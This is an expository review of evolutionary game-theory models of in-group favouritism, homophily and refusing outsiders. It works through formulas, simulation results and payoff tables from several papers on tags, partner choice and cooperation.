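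A second set of runs tracked average help for insiders (x_in) and outsiders (x_out). With β = 0.01, c = 0.2, u = 0.01 and v = 0.1, help for insiders stayed high as the number of groups increased, while help for outsiders fell. With 15 groups and c = 0.15, x_in was highest and x_out lowest at an intermediate v.

Favouritism first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. In runs with 100 groups, c = 0.1, u = 0.002 and v = 0.1, it fell because the most successful strategy shifted from (1, 0) towards (0, 0). This is probably because under strong selection many imitators copy the first defector in a cooperative group, so the group fails before its helpers can found other groups.

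Such reversals are common in evolutionary games. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, generated random payoff tables for two-player games and ranked the strategies by how common they became at different intensities of selection. With three strategies, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games, and changes became much more frequent as the number of strategies grew. They studied well-mixed populations with rare mutation, so their percentages do not apply to a population with groups. But Fu's model has infinitely many strategies, and its simulations show the same kind of reversal.

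### Copying the label with the behaviour

The model also requires imitators to copy group and strategy together. If every imitator took a random group, ν would be very large and labels would carry no information. If imitators kept their own groups and copied only strategies, the groups would become alike.

Under this assumption, people in the model change groups all the time even when groups are "rigid" (ν = 0), because they join the group of whomever they imitate. Without random moves, nobody refounds an empty group, so groups die out one after another until a single one remains. Castes and many ethnic groups are rigid in a different sense, because their members can adopt an outsider's habits but not her identity, and so the groups persist. The result that rigid groups weaken favouritism therefore does not apply to them. The difficulty for such groups is that copying across boundaries makes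 their behaviour converge.

Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Efferson and others as evidence for joint copying. Participants repeatedly chose one of two arbitrary markers and an action in a coordination game, where players do well by matching each other's actions. They tended to change both marker and action or neither, and they came to prefer partners with their own marker. This only partly supports the assumption. In a coordination game nobody gains by displaying a marker and acting differently from its other bearers, but in the donation game a defector gains by doing exactly that. The participants' preference was also about whom to meet, which w_in and w_out represent, rather than whom to help.

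The evidence that groups are fluid has a similar limit. During the 2008 US primaries, supporters of Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton showed strong bias against each other in economic games, but the bias disappeared once the party had united for the general election. Group identities can evidently change within months. But in this case the two groups merged all at once, whereas in the model people switch groups one at a time and the groups stay separate.

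The outcome also depends on whether people compare the success of individuals, groups or both. In Fu's model people don't compare groups, so successful groups grow only because their members earn more and attract more imitators. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, separate the two kinds of comparison in a public goods game, in which cooperators contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally among all members. Individuals belong to several groups. To find someone to imitate, they first choose one of their groups and then one of its members, and success can guide either choice or both.

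Wang and colleagues measure the difficulty of cooperation by the smallest multiplier that favours it, divided by the average group size. At a value of 1, contributors get their own contribution back, so there is no longer a dilemma. Across five networks of political collaboration, the average was 0.10 when people chose whom to imitate by picking a group by its success and then a random member. It was 0.85 when they used success for both choices, and 1.21 when they picked a random group and then a member by success. Fu's rule is closest to using success for both choices, because picking individuals in proportion to payoff favours successful groups and then the successful people in them, who are often defectors. If real imitators judge mostly by how the group does, Fu's thresholds are probably too high, although Wang's model can't show this directly because individuals in it can't treat outsiders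 differently.

### Is conflict between groups necessary?

Fu and colleagues present their model as an alternative to explanations based on war. The hypothesis that altruism within groups and aggression between them evolved together goes back to Darwin, according to *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016). In two simulation models that Fu and colleagues discuss, one by Choi and Bowles and one by García and van den Bergh, selection favours bias only if groups fight and the winners replace the losers. A third model, by Lehmann and Feldman, gives analytical results, but conflict is still the driving force, and the model assumes infinitely many groups of fixed size.

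In Fu's model, groups neither fight nor replace one another, yet (1, 0) can be the most favoured strategy. This refutes the claim that favouritism always requires conflict. *The evolution of ethnocentrism* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) had already reported that favouritism could become widespread in a simulation without wars, even when individuals played the prisoner's dilemma only once.

Differences between groups matter in Fu's model even though the groups do not fight. Groups with many helpers grow faster because outsiders copy their members and join them. Helping insiders could not spread without this difference in growth, even though all the selection acts on individuals. Fu told the Harvard Gazette that "all you need is the group identity", but the model also requires a high enough b/c, several groups, a suitable rate of moving between them, and joint copying. In a later review, Masuda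 and Fu conclude more cautiously that favouritism does not easily arise on its own in theory, although it can evolve under some conditions.

In the conflict models, individuals can also harm outsiders at a cost to themselves, which is impossible in the donation game behind Fu's main result. Fu and colleagues report that their framework can produce costly harm too if individuals play a different game with outsiders that allows attacks. Showing that favouritism can evolve without war therefore does not show that hostility can, and the two may have different causes. In *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, Abbink and Harris (2019) found both among supporters of rival political movements in Thailand, but only favouritism in artificial groups.

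## When do separate preferences for meeting insiders and outsiders evolve?

Individuals in the model of favouritism could not refuse an interaction, so selection acted only on helping. *The Evolution of Homophily* instead lets individuals choose whom to interact with, but gives them nothing to decide once an interaction begins. Fu and colleagues wanted to explain why homophily is common in people, zebras and dolphins, even though partners who differ, such as a farmer and a baker, often have more to offer each other.

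### Interaction by mutual consent

Each of N individuals has one of M tags, a preference w_in for interacting with those who share its tag, and a preference w_out for interacting with those who don't. In the basic model, w_out is 1 − w_in. Individuals meet at random and interact only if both agree, so two individuals with w_in = 0.8 interact in 64% of their meetings if they share a tag and in 4% if they don't. When they interact, each receives a payoff of s if their tags match and d if they differ (a and b in the paper). If either refuses, both receive nothing. The payoff s might come from sharing a language, and d from having different skills.

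A newcomer copies both tag and preference. The preference mutates with probability u and the tag with probability v, as in the model of favouritism.

Because both sides must agree, a preference is worth more when others share it. Someone who accepts only outsiders never interacts with anyone in a population that accepts only insiders. Fu and colleagues give an example with two groups of N₁ and N₂ members, in which everyone in a group has the same preference. The members of group 1 earn more by all accepting only insiders than by all accepting only outsiders if

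s > N₂(1 − w₂)d/(N₁ − 1),

where w₂ is the w_in of group 2. With 50 people in each group and w₂ = 0.8, s only has to exceed about 0.2d. A mixed interaction may pay almost five times as much, but group 2 turns down four out of five of them. The example compares the habits of whole groups, so it explains why homophily can be profitable once it is established, but not how a single homophile gets started.

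### The threshold for homophily

Under weak selection, the average w_in is above one half if s > Kd, where

K = ν(μ + ν + 2)(M − 1) / [ν(μ + ν + 2) + (μ + 2ν + 3)M].

This K is unrelated to the slope K in the model of favouritism. In one of the paper's examples, N = 30, M = 3, u = 0.04 and v = 0.06. Then μ = 1.2 and ν = 1.8, so ν(μ + ν + 2) = 9 and μ + 2ν + 3 = 7.8. This gives K = (9 × 2)/(9 + 7.8 × 3) = 18/32.4 = 5/9. Homophily therefore evolves even if the payoff from same-type interactions is only 60% of the payoff from mixed ones. When Fu and colleagues set s to 5/9 of d, the distribution of preferences had two peaks, one at strong homophily and one at strong heterophily.

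In simulations with 50 individuals, the critical payoffs agreed well with the formula. With four tags and u = v = 0.06, K is exactly 1. Reducing the number of tags to two lowers K to 0.5, and reducing v to 0.02 lowers it to 0.47. Reducing the strategy mutation rate u to 0.01 has a much smaller effect, lowering K only to 0.91.

The next table shows how K depends on tag mutation when μ = 1.

| Tag mutations per N births (ν) | Pairs that share a tag, with ten tags | K with ten tags | K with two tags |
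|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 13% | 5.5 | 0.89 |
| Tags not inherited at all | 10% | 9 | 1 |

In the last row, K equals M − 1. If everyone's tag is random, an individual meets M − 1 outsiders for every insider, so the payoff from interacting with an insider must be M − 1 times as large to make up for its rarity. When tags are inherited, insiders are more common and K is smaller. K is always below the ratio of mixed to same-type pairs, because an insider is more likely than an outsider to have inherited the same preference and therefore to consent.

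### Why homophily can win although mixed meetings pay more

Christakis and Fowler (2014), two members of the team, later offered an intuitive explanation in *Friendship and natural selection*. They compare populations in which one preference has already taken over. In a homophilic population, everybody ends up with the same tag, so every meeting is beneficial. A heterophilic population needs several tags, and some of its meetings are still between individuals with the same tag, who gain nothing from each other.

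If three tags are equally common, a third of all meetings in a heterophilic population yield nothing, so its members earn an average of 2d/3 per meeting, while members of a homophilic population earn s. By this comparison, homophily does better if s exceeds 0.67d with three tags, or 0.9d with ten. But K can be far lower than either number, so the comparison is only part of the answer.

The rest of the explanation is that tags disappear by chance when tag mutation is rare. Most individuals then share the same tag, and those looking for outsiders find few. Homophily reinforces this pattern because homophiles with a common tag find more partners, which makes the tag even more common. Heterophily instead favors rare tags, which keeps the tags about equally frequent. Fu and colleagues found that homophilic populations usually have one dominant tag, though another occasionally replaces it in a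 rapid transition.

With two tags, K is below 1 at any mutation rate, so homophily evolves whenever the two payoffs are equal. With ten tags and μ = 1, K is below 1 only if ν is below 2.

As both mutation rates approach zero, selection favours every preference above 1/√3, or about 0.58, whatever the value of d. Fu and colleagues describe this result as favouring even weak heterophiles, but 0.58 is above one half, so the result excludes weak heterophiles and some weak homophiles. At such low mutation rates, nearly everyone has the same tag, and two individuals interact with a probability equal to the product of their w_in values. A high w_in is therefore a willingness to interact at all, and hardly a preference for one's own type.

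Fu and colleagues also considered populations in which similar individuals are more likely to meet. If a fixed percentage of interactions is always between individuals of the same type, the threshold falls by the same percentage. At 40%, for example, a K of 5/9 becomes an effective threshold of 1/3.

### Letting the two preferences evolve separately

In the extension where w_in and w_out evolve independently, Fu and colleagues found that the average w_in exceeds the average w_out under the same condition, s > Kd. Under this condition, individuals with w_in above w_out also outnumber those with the opposite bias.

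The condition only determines which average is higher. As long as s and d are both positive, accepting more partners of either kind raises an individual's payoff, so selection raises both averages above one half. Under weak selection, average w_in exceeds one half by s/(Kd) times as much as average w_out does. With equal payoffs and K = 5/9, this ratio is 1.8, so average w_in might be 0.518 when average w_out is 0.510. Such a population is homophilic by the paper's definition, yet it accepts outsiders more often than it would without selection. Average w_out falls below one half only if d is negative, meaning that interacting with outsiders lowers an individual's payoff.

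Chen, Chen and Fu (2025), in *Evolution of Sociality*, study individuals with two yes-or-no preferences, one for insiders and one for outsiders, and derive the conditions under which a population becomes more homophilic. The four possible strategies are to accept everyone, only insiders, only outsiders, or nobody. If mutation produces all four equally often, the condition for average w_in to exceed average w_out under weak selection is again s > Kd. Restricting preferences to yes or no therefore doesn't change which bias is stronger.

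### What happens when selection is strong

Ramazi, Cao and Weissing (2016), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Homophily and Heterophily*, doubted that the model explains why homophily is so common. When there are many tags, most meetings are with outsiders, so heterophily should have the advantage. The effects are also tiny, with the average w_in differing from one half by only 0.01 or 0.02 in most of the original paper's examples. They mainly objected that the original paper largely neglects individuals who interact with anybody. Individuals get a positive payoff from every interaction and nothing from a refused meeting, so they have no reason to be selective.

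They therefore studied the model under much stronger selection. They chose parents in direct proportion to payoff, so an individual who never interacts leaves no offspring. Their populations had 1,000 members and ten tags, and both mutation probabilities were 0.001. For these values, Fu and colleagues' formula gives a K of about 0.6.

In the simplest version, individuals accept either only insiders (homophilic) or only outsiders (heterophilic). Ramazi and colleagues started with equal numbers of both and equally common tags, and ran 100 simulations for each of 20 ratios of same-type to mixed payoff (s/d). Virtually all runs with s/d of 6.5 or less ended with everyone heterophilic and all ten tags present. Runs with s/d of 7.5 or more ended with everyone homophilic and a single tag. Homophily thus required a same-type payoff about seven times the mixed payoff.

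At the start of these runs, nine in ten meetings are with outsiders, so the two strategies earn the same when s/d is 9. The actual threshold is lower because some tag always becomes slightly more common by chance. Homophilic individuals with that tag then find more partners, so the tag spreads and homophily earns more.

The gap between 0.6 and 7 comes from strong selection combined with the starting point. Restricting individuals to pure strategies does not cause it, since under weak selection K is the same whether w_in can take any value or only 0 and 1. Under strong selection, the strategy that gets ahead early takes over, because a rare mutant with the opposite preference cannot find a willing partner. Starting with ten equally common tags gives heterophily a large initial advantage. If the same simulations had begun with a single tag, homophiles would have won at any positive s, because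 heterophiles would have had nobody to interact with. Under weak selection, the population passes through many distributions of tags, including those dominated by one tag, and K reflects the average over all of them. Ramazi and colleagues write that the outcome depends as much on the initial conditions as on the payoffs.

They also considered tags that individuals receive at random at birth. Homophily then spreads only if the share of homophiles already exceeds (M − 1)/(M − 1 + s/d). With ten tags and equal payoffs, this threshold is 90% of the population.

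### Adding individuals who accept everyone

The objection about indiscriminate interaction doesn't depend on the starting point in the same way. When Ramazi and colleagues added a strategy of accepting everyone, it tended to dominate the other two strategies, and what happened to those two depended on which kind of interaction gave the higher payoff.

If s is larger than d, heterophiles disappear and one tag eventually takes over. Homophiles and indiscriminate individuals then behave identically, because no outsiders are left to refuse. Their shares fluctuate by chance and are equal on average. Ramazi and colleagues add that if telling tags apart reduced fitness at all, homophily would soon disappear from such a population.

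If s is smaller than d, homophiles disappear and all the tags survive. Most individuals are indiscriminate, but heterophiles also persist, which is surprising because they do worse than indiscriminate individuals with the same tag. They survive because they are more common among bearers of rare tags, who have more of the profitable mixed meetings.

Suppose 60 people are red and 40 are blue, with s = 0.1 and d = 1. All the reds accept everyone, as do 10 of the blues, while the other 30 blues accept only reds. The average payoffs per meeting are then:

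| | Red | Blue | Average over both tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Accepts only outsiders | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Among blue individuals, those who accept everyone get a slightly higher payoff than heterophiles. Heterophiles still have a higher average payoff overall, because they all have the rarer tag. Cooperators in segregated groups could get a higher average payoff than defectors in the same way.

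### When homophily persists

In the last version, w_in and w_out evolve separately, as in the extension by Fu and colleagues, but mutations change them in small steps, and nobody interacts at the start. In the long run, individuals always interacted indiscriminately. If mixed interactions gave higher payoffs, both preferences rose to 1 and many tags survived. If same-type interactions gave higher payoffs, w_in rose to 1 and one tag took over, leaving no outsiders, so w_out had no effect and drifted.

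Before reaching that outcome, some populations were homophilic for thousands of generations. Paradoxically, this happened only when same-type interactions paid less than mixed ones.

The explanation lies in how preferences affect the success of tags. If everybody has the same w_in and w_out, a common tag does better than a rare one when

s × w_in² > d × w_out²,

and worse when the inequality is reversed. Each preference appears squared because both partners must consent. Suppose d is twice s. A common tag then has the advantage only if w_in is more than 1.4 times w_out.

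In the simulation with these payoffs, a mutant with a higher w_in and a still low w_out happened to carry a fairly common tag. Its descendants interacted with one another, so the tag spread, which made a high w_in more valuable. This runaway process raised w_in to 1 and eliminated the other tags. The population was now fully homophilic, with w_out close to zero. Almost no one would interact with newcomers who had a different tag, so their tags did not spread.

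Homophily lasted as long as it did because there were so few outsiders that refusing them barely reduced payoffs. Selection therefore had little effect on w_out, which drifted up and down until, after roughly 7,000 generations, it passed √(s/d), or about 0.71. Rare tags then became advantageous, diversity returned quickly, and w_out rose to 1.

When same-type interactions gave twice the payoff of mixed ones, the order was reversed. The population first became heterophilic, because most meetings were with outsiders. After about 900 generations, a high w_in became linked to a tag that happened to be common, and that tag took over. When tags were assigned at random at birth, both preferences went straight to 1.

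### How well the models explain observed homophily

The two papers differ more in interpretation than in mathematics. As Ramazi and colleagues point out, the supplement to the original paper already shows that accepting everyone does better than a bias toward either group when both payoffs are positive. The tiny deviations from one half are not evidence against the original result, since weak selection produces small deviations by construction. The condition s > Kd correctly identifies which of two rising preferences is higher. But it does not explain why anyone would turn outsiders away, and on that question Ramazi and colleagues have the better argument.

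Evidence from real populations doesn't settle the question. Fu and colleagues estimated w_in from social networks of people, dolphins, colobus monkeys and zebras, with groups defined by sex, age or race. All eleven estimates were above one half, ranging from 0.53 to 0.68. They depend on the assumption that w_out = 1 − w_in. But when both sides must consent to an interaction, the pattern of interactions determines only the ratio of the two preferences. The highest estimate, for American adults grouped by sex, is w_in = 0.68 and w_out = 0.32, but people who accept every insider and 47% of outsiders would produce the same pattern.

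Sex and age are also poor examples of the tags in the model, because offspring and imitators do not copy them. For two equally common sexes, the formula gives K = 1. Homophily by sex would then evolve only if same-sex interactions had higher payoffs, which is much less surprising than homophily evolving when interactions within a group have lower payoffs.

Christakis and Fowler tested a prediction derived from the model, that friends should be similar at more places in the genome than they are dissimilar. They compared 1,367 pairs of friends in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study, with about 1.2 million pairs of strangers drawn from the same people. Without adjustment for ancestry, friends were about as genetically similar as fourth cousins, which a preference for friends of the same ethnic background could explain. With strict controls for ancestry, friends had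 a greater number of strongly similar genetic variants than strangers did, but also a greater number of strongly dissimilar ones. Neither finding shows the payoffs of the interactions, so the study cannot test whether homophily evolves when mixed interactions have higher payoffs.

Ramazi and colleagues suggest that similarity may instead help people coordinate. *The Evolution of Homophily* assumes a value for s, but coordination could explain why s is larger than d. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in an Amazonian population, describes a model by McElreath and others in which people gain from interacting with those who follow the same norm. People choose partners by a visible marker and copy both norms and markers from successful people nearby. Groups with different markers and norms then form spontaneously, and people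 gain more from interacting within their group than across groups. According to the same study, a shortcoming of such models is that they impose the interaction between groups instead of deriving it from people's decisions.

Even then, a preference for insiders needs another explanation if interacting with outsiders is still beneficial. Limited time is one, because a person who can have only a few partners gives up a better interaction by accepting a worse one. But in the models of Fu and Ramazi and their colleagues, refusing a partner never frees anyone to meet another.

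These models are also not social dilemmas. Every interaction benefits both sides, so nobody can exploit a partner. In the donation game, a cooperator can avoid a loss by refusing to interact with a defector, but in these models being more selective never prevents a loss. The results therefore do not show that homophily promotes cooperation. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) address that question in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, where homophily is fixed. When payoffs depend on how partners behave, individuals may even prefer outsiders. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), where partners play a prisoner's dilemma, two equally common types that prefer each other can persist. One type values its partner's payoff as much as its own if the partner is of the other type, but is selfish towards its own type.

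## When does refusing to deal with outsiders sustain cooperation?

In the donation game, refusing a partner can prevent a loss, which it cannot do in the models of homophily. A cooperator expects to earn bp − c from a partner who cooperates with probability p. If p is below c/b, this is less than the 0 she earns by refusing him. With b = 3 and c = 1, she should refuse anyone whose chance of cooperating is below one third if they would meet only once.

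If pairs can meet repeatedly, a player can accept a stranger and leave him if he defects. She loses 1 to each defector she tries, but she judges partners by what they do, so she needs to know nothing about their group. She can also be less cautious. If cooperative pairs last ten rounds, she gains 20 from a cooperator and loses 1 to a defector, so a stranger with a one in ten chance of cooperating is worth trying. If she refuses a whole group in advance, she avoids losing to its defectors but also misses its cooperators.

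### Leaving a partner who defects

In the standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players stay together until chance ends the game, and the only way to punish a defector is to defect in return. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Out-for-tat, which Hruschka and Henrich (2006) discuss, also starts by cooperating but leaves when the partner defects. Unlike tit-for-tat, it therefore changes who meets whom. Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006), in *My Way or the Highway*, point out that tit-for-tat is unusual in leaving pairings unchanged, since kin selection and group selection both depend on individuals associating selectively.

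The option to leave also lets defectors escape retaliation. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) argues that ordinary repeated games do not fit societies in which people can cheat and run away. If everyone plays out-for-tat with b = 3 and c = 1, each earns 2 a round, but someone who defects and moves to a new partner every round earns 3. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) explains that no equilibrium exists in which everybody cooperates from the first round of every new pair.

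The remedy is to make new partnerships less attractive. In a trust-building phase, both partners defect for one or more rounds, then cooperate only if the other has stayed. Let δ be the probability that chance does not end the pair after a given round. With one round of trust-building, an honest player earns nothing in the first round and 2 in each later one, an average of 2δ per round. A cheat earns nothing in the first round and 3 in the second if the pair survives that long, then has to start again with a new partner. The cheat's average is 3δ/(1 + δ), which is no more than 2δ if δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.8, the honest player earns 1.6 a round and the cheat 1.33. If δ is between one third and one half, the phase has to be longer to deter cheating, and below one third no length deters it.

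The option to leave can increase cooperation overall, even though each new pair loses some cooperation at the start. Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players with and without this option. Strategies could respond to a partner's past moves in almost any way, and players without a partner met at random and knew nothing about each other's history. For every combination of b and δ, cooperation was at least as high with the option as without it. Averaged over b from 1 to 6 (with c = 1) and δ from 0.01 to 0.95, cooperation was 42% higher with the option. Including higher values of b would make this figure somewhat smaller.

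One cause is assortment. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both cooperate after one round of trust-building. One punishes a defection by defecting for as long as the pair lasts, the other by leaving. For b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, their model gives these payoffs per round:

| | Punishing by defecting | Punishing by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a lone defector | 0.48 | 1.33 |
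| Payoff of cooperators when half the population defects | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Payoff of defectors when half the population defects | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Assortment (r) when half the population defects | 0 | 0.47 |

A lone defector does better against people who leave, because they free him to exploit somebody else. But when defectors are common, cooperators who have found each other stay together, while defectors keep returning to a pool of mostly other defectors. The gap in payoff between cooperators and defectors then grows from 0.48 to 0.71. The r of 0.47 here, without any groups, is also higher than the 0.36 that complete segregation produced between a group with 80% cooperators and one with 20%.

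The other cause is that populations escape more quickly from universal defection. Suppose a mutant who defects and then leaves appears in a population where everyone defects. She earns the same as everyone else, so her strategy can take over by chance. Once it has, anyone who stays for a second round must be a new kind of player, so a mutant who cooperates with those who stay will cooperate only with others like herself. This escape route works for any δ, whereas the routes available without the option to leave require partnerships that last long enough for reciprocity to be beneficial.

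Russell, Leung and Turrini found a similar pattern in agents trained with reinforcement learning and given no built-in rule for choosing partners. In the first rounds with a partner, the agents defected and stayed, and then they adopted tit-for-tat and out-for-tat. *Walk Away in groups* simulates a still simpler rule, in which individuals leave any group that gives them low returns. It reports that cooperators have an advantage when individuals tolerate little defection, even though nobody identifies who defected or looks at a label.

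### Refusing outsiders before they act

*Partner selection and evolution of out-group avoidance* (Takesue, 2024) adds groups to this kind of game. Each agent belongs to one of two groups, which matter only because pairs within a group are more likely to continue than pairs between groups. An agent can cooperate, defect, or leave and search for another partner, and its choice can depend on the partner's group and on the previous round. It can leave at the start, so it can refuse a partner who has not yet acted.

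In Takesue's simulations, agents evolved cooperative strategies towards insiders, including tit-for-tat and out-for-tat. When they met outsiders, they left at once.

In this model, the group label indicates how long a partnership can last, not whether a partner will cooperate, and both groups evolve under the same rules. In the terms used for group bias above, F can be zero, so avoiding outsiders need not produce any assortment. Takesue suggests that the model could explain in-group favouritism without enmity. Its agents help only insiders because they stay away from outsiders, as in the first version of Mara.

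### What a refusal costs

A worked example shows why the length of partnerships can matter so much. Suppose 70% of potential partners cooperate, in both groups, and half of all meetings are with insiders. A cooperator leaves defectors after one round. Cooperative pairs last 10 rounds on average among insiders and 2 with outsiders. With b = 3 and c = 1, one new partner is then worth:

| | Insider | Outsider |
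|---|---|---|
| Expected total payoff | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 1 = 13.7 | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Expected number of rounds | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 |

If she accepts everyone, she meets insiders and outsiders equally often and earns (13.7 + 2.5)/(7.3 + 1.7) = 16.2/9 = 1.8 a round. If she refuses outsiders, she turns away one on average for every insider she finds. When each refusal takes t rounds, during which she earns nothing, her average is 13.7/(7.3 + t). Refusing outsiders therefore raises her average only if t is less than 13.7/1.8 − 7.3, or about 0.31. Her average would rise by only 4%, to 1.88, if refusals took no time, and would fall to 1.65 if each took a full round.

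Long partnerships are valuable here because they reduce the number of strangers she has to try. With a cooperator from either group she earns 2 a round, but a partnership with an outsider soon ends, and she then faces another 30% risk of meeting a defector. If all potential partners cooperated, short partnerships would be as good as long ones, and she could never gain by refusing outsiders.

The next table shows how many rounds a refusal can take before refusing outsiders stops being worthwhile, for different shares of cooperating outsiders. In every case, 70% of insiders cooperate.

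| Outsiders who cooperate | Their cooperative pairs last 2 rounds | Their cooperative pairs last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03 | never worthwhile |
| 70% | 0.31 | never worthwhile |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Refusing to deal with outsiders is worthwhile only if a refusal takes less than a full round, even where three in ten outsiders cooperate and their partnerships are short. Refusal is therefore a good policy mainly when players can easily find new partners, which is also when they lose least by leaving a defector.

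These figures hold outsiders' behaviour fixed, but short partnerships also give both sides less reason to cooperate. In the example, someone already paired with a cooperator earns 2 a round, 0.2 more than the 1.8 she can expect on average. Staying with an insider for another ten rounds therefore earns her 2.0 more than looking for someone new, while staying with an outsider for another two rounds earns her 0.4 more. Defecting and then moving on earns her 3 in a single round, 1.2 more than the average, so she gains by cheating the outsider but not the insider.

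An agent and an outsider each have an incentive to defect against the other. If both defect, they use up a round and earn no payoff, so leaving immediately is better when refusing takes less than a round. This is probably why the agents in Takesue's model evolve to leave without waiting to see what an outsider does. It also fits Takesue's conclusion that longer partnerships with insiders hinder interaction with outsiders, because the prospect of finding a lasting insider partner makes a short partnership easier to abandon. This explanation requires insider pairs to last longer than pairs with outsiders, which the model assumes. The assumption may well hold for neighbours or colleagues, but it does not hold for groups defined by arbitrary labels.

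### What group-based refusal adds

Before the first round, a player may know a new partner's group but has not yet seen how the partner behaves. Graser's players know nothing about a new partner, and each defector they try lowers their payoff. If outsiders really are more likely to defect, their group is useful evidence. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging individuals by the average of their group. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) describes it as rational but undesirable, and adds that people with limited powers of reasoning may discriminate more than the evidence justifies.

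Refusal can also make defection less rewarding. In the worked example, though, a defector who takes a new partner every round meets a cooperator 70% of the time and earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, more than the cooperator's 1.8, so the 70% could not last. Cooperators spend 93% of their rounds with other cooperators, compared with 70% for defectors, but the difference, r = 0.23, is below the required one third.

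Now suppose that everyone refuses outsiders and that each refusal takes a quarter of a round. A cooperator needs a new partner only about once every seven rounds and still earns 1.81 a round. A defector needs one after every round, so its payoff falls to 2.1/1.25 = 1.68. If 70% of potential partners cooperate, cooperators earn more than defectors whenever a refusal takes more than about 0.14 of a round. Any other delay in finding a partner would have the same effect, as does a trust-building phase, so group labels are not essential.

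Avoidance also divides one large population into smaller ones. *Preferential partner selection in an evolutionary study of Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that defectors can escape punishment in large populations by moving from partner to partner, but risk isolation in small ones. In its simulations, agents chose and refused partners by the payoff they expected from them, and most populations became almost fully cooperative. But when refusing reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, some populations ended with everyone isolated, which prevented cooperation as well as defection.

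Someone who refuses every outsider but never leaves an insider has no protection against defectors in their own group, so cooperation among Takesue's insiders still depends on strategies that respond to what a partner does. Refusing partners by type is enough only if belonging to the accepted type guarantees cooperation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* describes such a type, called "parochial efficient", whose members care only about interactions with their own type and, within those, about the partners' joint payoff. Because these preferences define the type, a selfish individual who only looked like a member would not belong to it. According to the paper, this type can prevail in the long run in any game, because its members both seek each other out and cooperate efficiently.

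Kinship is an imperfect sign that two individuals share a tendency to help, but it is more informative than an arbitrary label because relatives are more likely than strangers to share that tendency. Individuals that discriminate by kinship can help some partners more and others less, so biologists have argued that the total amount of help could rise or fall. *Kin-discriminating partner choice promotes the evolution of helping* (Scott, Wild and Gardner, 2025) concludes that using kinship to choose partners makes helping more likely to evolve. Most ethnic or political labels are much weaker evidence than kinship of a shared tendency to help.

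### What it loses when outsiders would have cooperated

If 70% of outsiders would cooperate, a player who refuses ten of them avoids three defectors but gives up seven cooperators. If she instead accepted all ten and left the defectors after one round, she would lose 3 to the defectors and gain 28 from the cooperators, even if each cooperative pair lasted only two rounds. Whether refusing is a mistake depends on how soon she can find an insider instead. In a small group, or one whose members already have partners, that could take a long time.

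Refusal also prevents people from discovering that they are wrong about outsiders. Someone who leaves partners who defect will notice if outsiders become more cooperative, because more of her trial partnerships succeed, but someone who refuses all outsiders on sight gets no such evidence. Refusal also makes it harder for cooperation with outsiders to evolve, since a mutant who would cooperate with them gains nothing while they all refuse to deal with her. *Redefining Fitness* suggests that cooperation between groups could grow if people gradually extended it to selected outside groups that they can recognise, which is impossible if they refuse every outsider before the first round.

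## Is preferring to meet similar others the same as preferring to help them?

People who refuse to meet outsiders and people who meet outsiders but never help them both help only insiders. In the donation game, the two behaviors can also give the same payoff, because two people who meet and don't help each other each earn 0, as they would if they had never met. Models in which people meet only insiders therefore give the same condition for cooperation as models in which people meet everyone but help only insiders. The conditions differ once refusing a meeting has other consequences.

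### Biased helping

Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, built the model with whole-number tags that Sigmund describes. Everyone meets everyone, and an offspring's tag is occasionally one higher or one lower than its parent's. The population's tags form a loose cluster that drifts along the number line.

Under weak selection, the condition for cooperators to outnumber defectors depends on three probabilities, which Antal and colleagues calculated by tracing lines of descent back to common ancestors. Two random individuals share a tag with probability z, and share both tag and strategy with probability g. For three random individuals, h is the probability that the first two share a tag while the first and third share a strategy. In a large population the condition is

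bg − cz > (b − c)h, or b/c > (z − h)/(g − h).

On the left, bg is the help that cooperators receive from others with their tag, and cz is the cost of helping everyone with their tag. The right side subtracts the average gain in the population, because a type spreads only if it does better than average.

When tags change often and strategies rarely, strategy mutation lowers g slightly below z and lowers h 1.866 times as far. The threshold for b/c is then 1.866/0.866, or about 2.15 (exactly 1 + 2/√3). With b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio is above this threshold, so cooperators are the more common type.

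### Biased meeting

Chen and colleagues instead put the bias in who meets whom. In their 2026 model, each person has two visible traits, such as blood type and hair colour. Each trait has its own layer of interactions, in which people meet only those who share their value of that trait, so w_in is 1 and w_out is 0. A strategy is a pair of probabilities of cooperating, one for each layer. Each person's payoffs from the two layers are added together, and newcomers can copy anyone in the population, including people they would never meet.

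Write R for the payoff when both cooperate, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator, and P for mutual defection. In the running example these are 2, −1, 3 and 0. Under weak selection, people on average cooperate more than half the time on a layer if

σR + S > T + σP,

where

σ = (μ + ν + 1)[H(μ + 2ν + 3) + ν(μ + ν + 2)] / {(μ + ν + 3)[H(μ + 1) + ν(μ + ν + 2)]}.

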